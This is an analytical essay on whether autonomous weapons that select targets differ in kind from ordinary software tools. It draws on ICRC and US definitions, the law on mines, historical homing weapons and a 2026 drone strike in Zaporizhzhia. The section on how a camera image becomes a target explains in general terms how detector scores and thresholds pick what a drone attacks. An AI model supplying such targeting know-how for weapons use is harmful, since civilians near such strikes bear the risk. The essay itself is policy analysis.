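# Do AI systems that select military targets differ in kind from ordinary software tools?

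## What is being compared: programming languages, trained models and weapons

Armed forces now use software at most stages of an attack, from searching drone video for vehicles to aiming a ship's gun at an incoming missile. Some of it goes into autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. People disagree about whether these weapons differ in kind from ordinary software tools, meaning that they call for different concepts or rules, or are the same sort of tool with more automation. The answer affects whom to blame when a strike kills the wrong people. Governments have debated the weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026, they agreed to continue for another two years without opening negotiations on binding rules, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

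One side of the disagreement compares AI to a programming language. A programmer can write a payroll system and a drone's control software in the same language, and nobody blames the language or its designers for what the drone hits. On this view, AI is also a general tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the result. The other side replies that a payroll program never selects people to kill, that some drones now carry software that selects what to hit, and that a system that does this is no longer a tool.

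The word "AI" covers several different things in that exchange, and a weapon built on software has several layers.

### The layers of a software-driven weapon

The hardware, the physical computer, is at the bottom. One example is the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and smart cameras. Outlook India (2026) reports that investigators identified one in the wreckage of a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine.

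The programming language is the layer above the hardware, the notation in which people write instructions for the computer. Ada is a good test case because the US Defense Department commissioned it in the 1970s to replace the hundreds of languages used for the software in its weapons and other equipment. Ada's designers wanted the compiler (the program that turns written code into machine instructions) to catch mistakes early. It rejects, for instance, code that adds a number declared as a distance to one declared as a speed. Despite Ada's military origin, nothing in the language specifies what a tank looks like or when to shoot at one, and Boeing's engineers used it for much of the software in the 777 airliner.

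A software library is a collection of ready-made routines that programmers use instead of writing their own. OpenCV is a free library for handling images. Its routines for finding edges or following a patch of pixels from one video frame to the next can run on both a car-park camera and a drone.

A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from numerical settings fitted to example data rather than from hand-written rules. YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, takes a picture and returns boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a score between 0 and 1. The available labels depend on the pictures its developers trained it on. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, notes that self-driving cars and weapons rely on very similar computer vision, though the training data may differ. Ada is the same language in payroll software and in drones, but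 a detector trained to find armoured vehicles holds a description of a target in its settings. General-purpose models, such as large language models, also belong to this layer, and their makers supply them for many uses.

The top layer is the finished weapon, in which someone has connected the lower layers to sensors, a steering system and an explosive or a gun. The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that finds and shoots down incoming missiles, is an example. In a drone with an object detector, a few lines of ordinary code might discard every box that scores below 0.8, pick the highest-scoring box that remains and steer towards it. Similar code in a car would apply the brakes. In the drone, the model and the code select the target together, with a warhead attached, so the selection is hard to place in any single layer.

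A weapon also doesn't need every layer. The Phalanx entered service in 1980, long before trained object detectors were practical, and a landmine can work without software. The two sides can both be right, because "AI is a tool like a programming language" is mostly a claim about trained models before anyone has built them into anything, while "a system that picks its own targets is no longer a tool" is about finished weapons, some of which contain no AI.

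### The steps of an attack

Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage the "kill chain". Accounts divide it differently, but five steps are enough here. Software can perform any of them. The clearest guide to which steps change a weapon's category is the glossary of Directive 3000.09 (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The glossary defines "semi-autonomous" weapons as those meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

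| Step | What it involves | What software can do | Semi-autonomous if software does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Searching an area and detecting objects | Scan video or radar and alert the operator | Yes |
| Identify | Settling what an object is | Label a shape as a truck or a launcher | Yes |
| Select | Settling which object to attack | Pick one object among those that fit a description | No |
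| Strike | Applying force | Time the shot, or steer a drone into the object | Yes, if an operator selected the object |
| Assess | Checking the result | Compare images from before and after | The glossary does not cover this step |

Software may therefore run almost the whole chain, including the final seconds before impact, without making the weapon autonomous under the American definition, as long as a person selects the target. With Ukraine's newer interceptor drones, for example, the operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target, according to the country's defence ministry, as reported by Outlook India. This is lock-on guidance, in which software steers a drone for the last stretch to a target a person has already designated.

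Suppose a drone is sent to attack one of three trucks on a road. Navigation brings the drone to the road and involves no target. Tracking follows each truck from one video frame to the next, so that the software does not confuse them when they overtake each other. If an operator then taps the second truck on a screen, the drone can do everything else without selecting a target. Selection means choosing which of the three trucks to attack. It determines which driver dies, even though it may need very little computing, perhaps only a comparison of three scores.

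### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has pressed governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons which, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", where "engage" means apply force. After activation, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, which is a description such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. The user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the ICRC, explains that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

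That definition covers mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears) and guns like the Phalanx. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a predefined target. The ICRC also sets aside decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. An older version (ICRC, 2016) grouped some of these functions together by defining "select" as searching, detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting. Under that wording, someone could have argued that good tracking software was already partway to an autonomous weapon. The current exclusion of lock-on guidance makes that argument harder to defend.

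The American directive uses similar wording, covering any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it still defines an operator as a person. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to that edition.

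The directive also defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A commander who orders a weapon to hit any tank of a certain model in a certain valley has therefore chosen a type and an area, and left the selection to the machine. The United Nations expert group that negotiates on lethal autonomous weapons made nearly the same distinction. Its draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) stated that a system can still meet its description of such weapons when an operator has set the parameters of the target. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a text in September 2026. The distinction survived, and a United Nations transcript records the group's understanding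 that a formation the attackers themselves picked out is a specific group, while a class of objects within which the system determines what to hit is not.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less sharp in practice than on paper. Some homing missiles switch on their seekers only after launch and lock on to whatever they then find. The US Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's field of search when it switches on. The same missile, running the same code, can therefore fall on either side of the line depending on where and how a crew fires it, so a difference in kind, if there is one, could not always be found by examining the weapon itself.

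### In, on and out of the loop

Much public discussion uses another set of terms, which sorts weapons by a person's place in the machine's loop of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it can fire by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it closely enough to step in.

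These descriptive terms have no agreed legal meaning, and writers apply them differently. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, quotes Human Rights Watch as using "on the loop" for weapons that select their own targets while supervised by an operator who can override them. *Warfare* classes a self-aiming rifle as on the loop although a human selects its target, which would make the rifle semi-autonomous in American terms. It classes the Phalanx as out of the loop because no human reacts nearly as fast as the gun, although a human may oversee it. Under the Human Rights Watch wording, a supervised Phalanx would be on the loop. A Pentagon targeting document adopted in April 2026, described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, uses "in the loop" to mean that "a human initiates actions", which is so broad that switching on a sentry gun might qualify.

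Scherer separates direction (how far people specify what the weapon does, including its target) from monitoring and control (whether they can watch it and change what it is doing). Terms such as "human in the loop" conflate the two. A fire-and-forget missile has complete human direction and no control after launch, so whether it has a human in the loop depends on whether the term refers to choosing the target or being able to call the missile back. The legal definitions mostly concern target selection. The US directive counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it, and the ICRC says that an operator supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time.

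*Warfare* concludes that the difference between a human being on the loop and out of the loop is one of degree. That seems right about supervision, since an operator may have ten seconds or half a second to react, and may be watching one weapon or fifty. But it doesn't show that the difference between a person selecting the target and software selecting it is also one of degree.

### Three meanings of "differs in kind"

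Somebody who says that a target-selecting system differs in kind from a tool may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

One possible difference is in how the system works. A trained model gets its behaviour from examples, while a payroll program gets it from written rules, and perhaps that difference is deep enough to need its own concepts. But it doesn't separate systems that select targets from those that don't. A spam filter learns from examples and is harmless, and the Phalanx naval gun system selects targets without having been trained.

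Another claim is that these systems choose, and no tool chooses. Landmines are a problem for this claim. If matching a target to a profile counts as choosing, then a mine's pressure plate chooses, and armies have used something more than a tool for well over a century. Defenders of the claim can accept this, or they can require more than selection, as some official and academic definitions do. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require an "artificial agent" able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that agency in the full sense includes being able to take responsibility, so the definition would cover only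 science fiction. They want a starting definition that does not prejudge the later debate. That is good advice for the question of tools too, because whether a weapon is a tool should be settled by argument rather than by definition. *Warfare* disagrees with the claim's defenders and holds that only tools exist today, even if the order to fire now consists only of turning a device on.

The remaining claim, that different rules of responsibility should apply, does not follow from the other two, though people often treat it as if it did. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 classes AI-written code as unverified and requires human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, but still holds developers fully accountable for the code. The ICRC thinks that autonomous weapons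 take a choice away from the user and wants new prohibitions for that reason, yet it insists that the humans who plan and carry out attacks remain accountable for judging whether those attacks are lawful.

The argument from payroll and drones makes the same jump in the opposite direction. It concludes that the user must answer for the result because AI resembles a programming language. Even if the resemblance holds, the argument needs a further premise linking it to responsibility. Many legal systems hold a dog's keeper liable for a bite, although the dog is not a tool and, in some sense, chose whom to bite. A driver whose brakes fail because of a manufacturing fault may not be liable, although a car is a tool.

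## The argument that selecting targets makes a system more than a tool

People who say that a target-selecting weapon is no longer a tool need a premise about responsibility just as much as people who compare AI with a programming language do. They usually have one, though they rarely spell out the whole argument, which goes like this:

1. With an ordinary tool, a person settles what the tool acts on.
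2. An autonomous weapon settles, after the last human act, which person or object it strikes.
3. To settle that is to decide, and not merely to execute somebody else's decision.
4. Responsibility for a decision lies with whoever makes it or controls it.

Conclusion: an autonomous weapon differs in kind from a tool, and the rules for tools do not fit it.

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, made an early version of this argument. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) said that earlier revolutions, such as gunpowder and nuclear bombs, had upgraded the weapons armies used, while autonomous weapons would also bring "a change in the identity of those who use them". The distinction between weapons and warriors could blur, he argued, because the weapons would make decisions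 about their own use. When he presented the report, he contrasted them with piloted drones, where a person decides whether to use lethal force. He said autonomous weapons have on-board computers "that decide who should be targeted" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

Heyns warned that "autonomous", applied to a robot, does not mean anything like free will or moral agency. He also accepted that people would stay in a "wider loop", setting the weapon's goals and choosing when to activate it. The argument therefore depends only on the claim that software now determines something that a person used to decide, not on any claim that robots are persons.

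Premise 2 has the best evidence behind it. It applies to weapons whose users cannot "choose, or even know, the specific target" (ICRC, 2026), but it is easy to misread as a claim about how much a weapon does after launch. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that Providence describes, switches on its own radar in flight and computes its own course, but premise 2 doesn't apply to it because the pilot has already chosen which aircraft to attack.

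Not knowing the target changes what the user has to work out beforehand. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who orders a strike on one truck at noon has to consider the people near that truck then. The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon has to make sure every possible strike would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. If the weapon searches a town for trucks for three hours, the user would have to consider every truck in the town and everyone who might walk past one in that time.

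Premise 3 is more doubtful, and depends on what "decide" means. In 2016, the ICRC said that machines "can and do effectively take decisions". But by 2025, it attributed talk of machine decisions to some proponents of the weapons, and insisted that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

The phrase "makes it or controls it" in premise 4 covers two different grounds for responsibility. If whoever makes a decision is responsible for it, and the machine made the decision, then the machine should be responsible. Heyns thought that impossible because robots have no moral agency, and the result might be a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. If whoever controls a decision is responsible for it, a commander who chose the area, the hours and the type of target may still have had enough control to be responsible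 for the strike. The argument therefore needs to show that the user has lost control over the decision, not just that the user did not pick the target.

### The tool view

Defenders of the tool view focus on the people responsible for a weapon. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the UN Security Council that nobody can hold AI accountable. Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, replied in Asia Times that this is true but superfluous, since nobody has ever held any inanimate object accountable. Landmines and unguided missiles have no human oversight in the deadliest part of their operation, yet no one asks whether they were at fault. She makes the same point about Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that relied on an automated system to calculate welfare debts. The scandal was about misfeasance by the government, and blaming the software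 would have made little sense.

Assaad argues that an AI weapon results from a long series of human choices, in which engineers design it, officials acquire it and commanders deploy it. Those choices produce the faults and limitations it has when it reaches the battlefield, and somebody could have intervened at each stage. She concludes that the people who chose to use the system in that context make the life-and-death decision.

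Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, reaches a similar position on legal grounds. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that the same requirement of human responsibility for the use of force applies to a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile and an autonomous weapon. The requirement comes from the general law on the use of force, so it would remain even if the Pentagon scrapped the directive.

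An article in Just Security argues that if people kill a child on the recommendation of an AI system that was not hacked and did not malfunction, the system produced the output its algorithms and code led to, and the humans were at fault. Militaries accept that machines are not legally responsible entities, and the article reasons that a machine that cannot comply with the law by being right also cannot break it by being wrong. This seems correct, but in the example a human receives the recommendation and should catch the mistake. With an autonomous weapon, nobody is in that position when the weapon picks its target, so the fault has to lie with people who acted earlier and knew less about the particular strike.

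Some defenders also think the rival argument does harm. The New York Times' *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), an opinion piece by a military ethicist who served in Iraq, warned that talk of killer robots puts moral responsibility on "sophisticated tools" and may absolve the programmers and officers who should bear it. The ethicist imagined a group of people carrying out by hand the same procedure that runs on a robot's chip. If an army organised that way would be no less troubling than the robot, then the moral problems of autonomous weapons are the ones that conventional war already has.

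The thought experiment counters the idea that silicon adds something sinister, but it is weaker as an argument about responsibility. In the imagined army, people carry out every step, and any of them could notice that the warm vehicle on the road is a school bus and refuse to go on. We could also blame them if they noticed and said nothing. Moving the procedure onto a chip keeps every step but removes those people. The programmers and commanders remain, as the ethicist says, but there are fewer people to answer for the strike, and they are further from it.

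Defenders of the tool view could make a better objection to premise 1 than most of them do. As worded, the premise is false of artillery, an ordinary weapon, because a crew that shells a wood where it believes soldiers are hiding doesn't decide which soldier dies. The argument can proceed with a weaker premise, that with an ordinary weapon a person decides either what it hits or where and when it lands. The gunners choose the wood and the minute, and just before firing they can check with an observer to find out who is in the wood. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the target or the exact place and time of the strike, because all three depend on what passes in front of the sensor.

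### Three drones written in the same language

Suppose a workshop builds three drones, programs them all in C++, fits them with identical warheads and sends them to the same stretch of road.

- The piloted drone sends video to a person, who sees a truck and steers into it.
- The rule-based drone contains a rule that a programmer wrote by hand. It attacks any object that is between five and nine metres long and at least 30 degrees warmer than the ground.
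- The trained drone contains a model fitted to thousands of labelled pictures of military trucks. It attacks the first object that the model scores above a set threshold.

Horowitz says weapons like the trained drone are now feasible. He describes a munition that flies to an area, switches on a seeker and runs an image classifier on the seeker's images, one after another, until it finds a Russian tank. The munition then attacks.

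All three drones use C++, so it can't explain any difference between them. Turning the piloted drone into the rule-based one takes perhaps a few dozen lines of code and no machine learning, but it means that nobody picks out a particular truck from the traffic, as the pilot did. The commander chose the road, and the programmer chose a length and a temperature, maybe a year earlier and in another country, that a coach full of passengers could also match.

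If a trained model replaces the rule, the target profile comes from examples instead of a programmer's measurements, and it can go wrong in ways that are harder to foresee. But the person who launches the trained drone knows no more about which truck it will hit than the person who launches the rule-based one. A drone can also have learning without target selection. If the workshop adds a trained model to the piloted drone to draw a box around every vehicle on the pilot's screen, the pilot still picks the truck.

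Comparing AI with a programming language therefore confuses two layers of the system. The trained drone still contains C++ code, and its trained model corresponds to the handwritten rule in the rule-based drone. Few people would call "attack anything warm and about as long as a truck" a neutral notation that its author can disown. Blaming "AI" for the problem is a similar mistake, because the rule-based drone raises the issue of target selection without containing anything that most engineers today would call AI.

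Official statements about a military's AI can have the same ambiguity, so they may not cover everything its weapons do. The revised American targeting document from April 2026 envisaged systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official later told reporters that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that selects and strikes targets once a crew switches it to automatic. The gun is an exception to the official's statement if "AI" includes the fixed rules in such guns, which Horowitz counts as "good old-fashioned AI", but not if the term covers only trained models.

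### Mines, torpedoes, ship guns and the Harpy

If premise 2 does not depend on learning, it should be true of some weapons that armed forces used long before trained models. At least four are candidates.

| Weapon | What the user settles | What settles the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | The spot where it lies | Whoever or whatever touches it, at any time |
| Acoustic homing torpedo | The moment and direction of firing, usually with one ship in mind | The propeller noise that reaches its receivers |
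| Ship-defence gun | The period when automatic mode is on | The speed and course of objects near the ship |
| Harpy | The area it searches | Which matching radar is transmitting there |

Premise 2 is true of the contact mine, the simplest case, even though it contains no software. A person lays the mine and leaves, and it may explode a day or ten years later under a warship, a ferry or a fishing boat.

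The acoustic homing torpedo is harder to classify. In September 1943, German submarines began firing the T5, which steered towards the propeller noise of the ships escorting Allied convoys. The submarine's captain normally aimed at a particular escort, but the torpedo could turn towards another source of noise. The Allies exploited this by towing noisemakers, which drew the torpedoes away. German crews had to dive and keep quiet after firing, in case the torpedo turned towards their own boat. The American Mark 24, which entered service the same year, also homed on sound, but aircraft dropped it where a submarine had just dived, so that submarine was usually the only thing it could find.

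A captain who fired into a crowded convoy left part of the selection to the torpedo, while an aircraft crew chasing a single submarine had effectively selected the target before releasing its weapon. Under the American rule for missiles that lock on after launch, both weapons might count as semi-autonomous if the crews kept other objects out of the seeker's view, which a captain could hardly ensure in the middle of a convoy.

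Ship-defence guns are built specifically to select targets automatically. If too many missiles approach a ship for the crew to handle, Horowitz explains, an operator can "flip on the algorithm", and the gun then picks and hits them itself. He says roughly 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, many of them of this sort. These guns can misidentify targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metallic material that confuse radar, to protect itself from a missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with several rounds, though nobody on the Jarrett had chosen to shoot at either.

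The Israeli Harpy is probably the older weapon that best fits premise 2. Its crew launches it without a designated target. It flies a search pattern, and when it identifies a signal as an enemy radar, it dives onto the source. By contrast, a pilot fires the radar-homing missile that Horowitz describes because he or she believes that a particular enemy radar is there. Nobody supervises that missile after launch either, and Horowitz points out that the radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. The two weapons can home on the same kind of signal and cause the same explosion. They differ in whether a person had a particular radar in mind at launch.

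A defender of the tool view could use these cases to argue that at least one premise is false, because together the premises imply that even a contact mine is more than a tool.

Heyns had a possible reply, because he distinguished "automatic" systems, which work in structured and predictable environments, from "autonomous" ones, which can function in open and changing environments where their actions may be unpredictable. On that basis, the old weapons are automatic, and the argument applies only to newer ones. But the distinction doesn't fit these weapons well. A mine's mechanism is predictable, but it can be laid in an unpredictable environment, such as a field that farmers cross. The Harpy searches open territory for radars whose positions its crew may not know. Heyns listed both the Phalanx and the Harpy as systems with "various degrees of autonomy", while saying that no state had yet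 deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Yet his definition was much the same as the American one, and both weapons meet it. Either the kind of weapon he warned about had existed for decades, or by "choice" he meant something more than selection and needed to explain what.

The first possibility seems more plausible, and it damages the argument less than it may appear to. The mine and the Harpy are consistent with premises 1 and 2, once premise 1 allows for artillery. They show that premise 2 describes a real property, which some weapons had long before AI. Describing a pressure plate as making a decision looks absurd, and that counts against premise 3. If there is a difference in kind, it is between weapons whose users pick the target and weapons whose users do not. Dividing AI from other software would instead group the trained drone with a spam filter, and the rule-based drone with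 a payroll program.

American policy already regulates weapons according to their type and how they are used. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection" but does not apply to mines or to munitions that an operator guides by hand. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts guns like the Phalanx from that review if an operator supervises them and they defend people or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive has separate principles for weapons that use AI, but none of these exemptions depends on whether a weapon uses it.

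The exemption for ship guns also suggests why few people object to them. An incoming missile is a military object wherever it is, and there is usually nobody inside it. *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* notes that campaigners for a ban worry about more sophisticated weapons that would target humans, even though mines and the Harpy also "select" their targets in some sense. So target selection alone doesn't explain the alarm. It also matters a great deal what the weapon can select and what it has to distinguish those targets from.

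### Why mines have their own rules

The law on mines is a test of the argument's conclusion. Governments have been writing special rules for mines for more than a century, which they would not have needed to do if the rules for ordinary weapons had fitted.

International rules on mines began at sea. Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the fighting ended. In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to prohibit drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. A protocol on landmines and booby traps followed in 1980. Governments soon found it too weak, and in 1996 they added requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. In 1997, most of the world's states went further and banned landmines designed for a person to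 trigger. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it.

The strongest evidence that target selection matters is how the law treats command-detonated mines. Two mines can have the same explosive and casing, but a soldier watching the road sets one off when an enemy patrol arrives, while the other explodes when someone steps on it. The 1997 treaty bans only the second, because no person chooses its victim. The ICRC likewise says that victim-triggered mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons and command-detonated mines are not.

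But that can be only part of the reason, because the 1997 ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, whose users don't pick the victim either. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) gives the more usual explanation, that international conventions treat landmines as indiscriminate because they explode under soldiers and civilians alike. If that were the only objection, it would not apply to a mine whose sensor could reliably tell the two apart, even though its user still wouldn't know whom it would kill.

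The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter smaller explosives called submunitions over an area, exempts some weapons on condition that they contain fewer than ten submunitions and that each can "detect and engage a single target object". Its drafters counted a form of automatic target selection in a weapon's favour because the alternative was dozens of bomblets landing on whatever was below. They did not rely on the sensor alone, and also required the submunitions to have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Legal commentators read "object" as meaning vehicles and equipment rather than people.

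These rules place extra duties on the people who use a mine, who must fence it, monitor it, limit its working life or not lay it at all. None of the rules makes the mine itself answerable. When Eritrea and Ethiopia brought claims over their war of 1998–2000, including claims about landmines, the parties before the commission were the two states. This supports Assaad's remark that nobody asks whether a landmine was at fault. But the remark settles little, because governments that never blamed the mine still concluded that the ordinary rules for weapons were not enough.

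The conclusion of the four-premise argument therefore combines two claims that the history of mines shows are separate. Weapons whose users don't pick the victim may well need rules that rifles don't. But it doesn't follow that these weapons are more than tools in any sense that moves responsibility away from their users. The law on mines instead tied users more closely to their weapons.

Mines are an imperfect model for drones because fencing off a weapon works only if it stays in place. In the ICRC's view, current technology and military developments are fuelling interest in autonomous weapons that cover larger areas for longer and attack a wider range of targets, perhaps even in cities. Its proposals would replace fences with limits on where and how long these weapons may operate, how many strikes they may carry out and what they may hit. They would also keep civilians out of the area.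 If a person cannot supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself, much as the 1907 convention required of drifting mines.

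## Drone strikes in which software chose the target

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was flying the drone and that its software had chosen the target. If they are right, the strike is a real case of the trained drone in the workshop example, but a messier one, because the drone missed and the people it killed were probably not what the software had selected.

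### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia's Molniya is a cheap plywood drone that explodes on impact. An operator normally flies it by radio, but *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a newer version that carries only a camera and a computer, and that navigates, searches for a target and attacks on its own. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets. The newer version has no radio link to jam and emits nothing that a drone detector could pick up. On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using it "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026).

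Three days later, drones attacked the city's petrol stations from the morning onwards, according to the head of the regional administration, quoted in Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation of the deadliest of these strikes. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises its findings. Operators launched the drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. None of the drones transmitted radio signals. The operators had not designated a target at the station, and the drone's software chose one on the final approach, most likely the propane tanks.

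The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Three people died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The first official account, in RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), gave two dead and nine wounded, and placed the impact on the grounds of the petrol station itself.

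### What investigators found and what they inferred

Investigators examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniyas that had hit the city. They found video cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, but no antennas for reaching an operator. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, which it sells for civilian uses. The data on the computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images and code. They said the code showed what kinds of objects the drone had been built to recognise and attack.

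Most of these findings don't show that software selected a target. The missing antenna means that nobody was steering by radio, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the drone could have followed a preprogrammed route. An operator can also fly a drone through a fibre-optic cable, though Beskrestnov said in July that a cable-controlled Molniya was still in testing. The terrain images explain how the drone found its way to the petrol station, but not how the target was chosen. The Jetson could run a target-selecting model, but it could equally run lock-on guidance. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, called it the "best evidence" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, a weaker claim than saying that software chose the target on 6 July.

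The public knows about the code mainly from what Ukrainian specialists told reporters, and accounts differ on where the code came from. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) says the readable computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider describes computers from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Reporters photographed computers inside two drones that, according to Rzeczpospolita, had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article.

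The point of impact also reveals little about what the drone was aiming for, because it hit a wall on the way to its target. That the propane tanks were the target is therefore an inference from what the code covered and where the operators had sent the drone. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this, according to Outlook India, and the investigators work for a country at war with it. The evidence that nobody was controlling the drone when it arrived is fairly strong. It seems likely that its software was choosing between objects and not flying to a stored position, but that conclusion depends on the code.

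According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said that if the findings were confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Several other reports left out the condition.

### How much the software had to choose

Two of the Ukrainians who commented on the drones disagreed about what they were. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the system a preprogrammed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Their dispute is over premise 3 of the argument, that settling which object to strike is a decision, so they could agree on every fact about the wreckage and still disagree.

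But the facts also leave open how much the software had left to choose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that they "selected a target category, not a victim". If the station had a single row of tanks and the operators knew about it, they had almost selected the target themselves, much as an aircraft crew did when it dropped a homing torpedo where one submarine had just dived. If the drone would have attacked any tank or fuel pump it recognised on the way in, the operators had chosen little more than the area. Головне в Україні's *NYT* reports that developers had trained the Russian systems to recognise several kinds of target, including petrol stations. If the drone was looking for a petrol station and its operators had sent it to one, it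 may only have been finding the target they had already picked.

The miss also limits what the case can prove. The three civilians died because people chose to attack a petrol station with civilians around it and the drone failed to clear a building, not because software mistook a person for a tank. A drone with lock-on guidance could have hit the same wall after an operator designated the same tanks. But the missing radio link removed the chance for someone watching the video to notice people sheltering by the wall and steer away, if they wanted to.

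### How a camera image becomes a target

In general, an object detector scores the objects in the camera image, and ordinary code then steers the drone towards the highest-scoring object above a threshold. The Russian software may differ in its details.

Suppose that a camera is approaching a petrol station and that the model has learned to find propane tanks. It marks three objects and labels all of them "propane tank":

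| Object in the image | Score | With a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Propane tank in the open | 0.91 | Picked, as the highest score |
| Propane tank half hidden by a van | 0.74 | Eligible, but not picked |
| White water tank | 0.66 | Discarded |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people shaped the choice. They decided that propane tanks were worth attacking, gathered the pictures, set the threshold at 0.7 and wrote the rule that the drone attacks the object with the highest score. None of them needed to know that this petrol station existed. At a threshold of 0.95, the drone would have attacked nothing in this image. At 0.6, the water tank would have been eligible, and the drone would have steered into it if the real tanks had been out of view. The rest depended on the scene. If the van had been parked in front of the other tank, the drone might have chosen the tank it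 rejected here.

A score measures how closely part of an image resembles the training examples that carried a label. It does not show whether the tank is full or who is standing next to it. A person beside the tank does not affect the procedure unless the developers have also trained the model to detect people and written a rule for that case. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman similarly describes AI in drones as a computing system that compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand and adjusts the flight, without understanding the situation as an operator does. However, most trained models keep only their numerical settings on board, not the example pictures, so nobody can look up which picture the tank matched.

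### When a person designates the target first

Lock-on guidance can use the same camera and computer and much of the same software, but the operator marks the target on the video first. If jamming then cuts the radio link in the last few seconds, the drone keeps flying towards that target.

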